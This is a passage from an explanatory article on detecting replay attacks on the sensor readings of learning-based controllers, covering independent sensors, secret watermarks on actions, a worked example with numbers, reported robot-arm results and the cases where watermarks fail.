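The limits on hypothesis testing all apply to the record the detector receives. An operator can raise the divergence by adding information the attacker can't see or can't alter. Franzmeyer and colleagues similarly call for better-protected observation channels and hardware-level defences.

An independent sensor is the simplest case. Suppose a ground radar also measures the lander's height, and the difference between the two readings normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker adds a constant $c$ to the lander's own reading, the average difference becomes $c$ and the divergence per step is $c^2/(2\times0.1^2)$. An error of 0.3 gives 4.5 nats, enough for reliable detection in one step. An error of 0.03 gives 0.045 nats per step, which adds up to 4.5 nats after 100 steps if the measurement errors are independent between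 steps. Even a perfectly accurate simulator doesn't help the attacker unless the attacker also controls the radar or its connection to the detector.

The operator can also change the system so that the attacker's model becomes outdated, which Rani and Franceschetti list as a moving target defence. For example, the lander could fly some missions with 10% less engine thrust. A flight simulated with the old thrust would then slow down too much whenever the engine fires. But the detector has to know about each change. If the agent must relearn its value estimates from scratch every time, its own error $\epsilon$ rises along with the attacker's, and the advantage may disappear.

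### How a secret watermark exposes replay

A watermark adds small random changes to the agent's actions and keeps them secret from the attacker. Genuine readings show the effect of each change, while replayed readings show the effect of old ones. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) sets out the calculation for a linear system, in which the next state is $A$ times the current state plus $B$ times the command, plus noise. If $z_t$ is the reading, $\bar u_t$ the policy's command and $e_t$ the secret change, the detector computes the residual

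$$r_{t+1}=z_{t+1}-Az_t-B(\bar u_t+e_t)$$

When the readings are true, the residual is only noise. If the attacker replays readings from $\tau$ steps ago and the policy gives the same command for the same reading, the residual is $B(e_{t-\tau}-e_t)$ plus noise. This residual correlates with the current secret change $e_t$, and the detector can test for that correlation.

In this made-up example, a cart rolls at constant speed and the policy commands no change. A secret nudge raises or lowers the speed by 1 centimetre per second at each step.

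| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret nudge | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Change in true readings | +1.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| Change in replayed readings | −0.9 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

The detector multiplies each nudge by the reported change and averages the products. The true readings give an average of 1.02, close to the expected value of 1. The replayed readings give −0.25, and this average would approach 0 over a long record. Someone who doesn't know the nudges sees nothing odd, because both rows of readings go up and down by about the same amount.

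In the divergence analysis, the secret counts as extra information for the detector, a case that Cachin covers. For the linear system with Gaussian noise, suppose the watermark's effect has $s$ times the variance of the noise. The divergence of a replay then rises from 0 to $\tfrac12\ln(1+s)$ nats per step. If $s$ is 0.1, this is 0.048 nats, so accumulating 3 nats takes about 63 steps. If $s$ is 1, nine steps are enough, but the actions are much less precise.

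*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The policy uses camera images, which have no known matrix $A$, so one network compresses each image into 64 numbers. A second network predicts these numbers up to four steps ahead from the watermarked commands. The detector accumulates the differences between the predicted numbers and those from the actual images.

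With the watermark, the detector caught 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, or about 37 steps. In the remaining episode, it had already raised an alarm before the replay started. Without the watermark, it caught none. However, it raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean episodes with the watermark and in none without it, so part of the difference may come from the detector being more sensitive in general. With so few episodes, the true false alarm rate with the watermark could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

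In a separate test, a persistent alarm stopped the robot arm. This reduced the number of attacked episodes in which the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm from 20 of 30 to none. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack. To brake safely, the robot used joint and velocity sensors that the attacker couldn't alter. Comparing those sensors' readings with the robot arm's position in the images might have exposed the replay even without a watermark.

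### When a watermark fails

A watermark doesn't protect against an attacker who can read it. If the attacker's simulator receives the commands after the robot has added the secret changes, the false readings will respond correctly to those changes. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe the changes. One way to hide them is to have the motor's own controller add them after the commands have passed over the link that the attacker monitors. The random numbers used to make the changes must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the generator and its starting value can reproduce them.

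An attacker can also leave the watermark intact and add an error to the live readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that a malicious sensor can pass the paper's two statistical tests only if the sensor's additive distortion power is zero, meaning roughly that the unexplained changes it adds average out to nothing over time. This guarantee covers only long-run averages. If the attacker adds 0.3 to every height reading, the false height still responds to each nudge exactly as the true one does. The error causes one unexplained jump when it begins, which has no effect on a long-run average, so the tests can miss an error that the radar would reveal at once.

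Larger changes make a watermark easier to detect but disturb the agent's work more. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) computes the best compromise for linear systems whose parameters the operator has to learn during operation. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength based on the current readings and how strongly the detector's output indicates an attack. The robot arm experiment used this approach.

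Policies that choose from a short list of actions need a different kind of watermark. A lander, for example, can't fire its engine slightly more often within a single step, so it would occasionally have to take a different action, which could be dangerous near the ground. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) describes an earlier watermarking algorithm for tasks with finitely many states and actions, with proven bounds on the average time between false alarms and the average detection delay. A policy that chooses some of its actions at random already has such a watermark, provided that the detector receives the chosen actions and the attacker does not.
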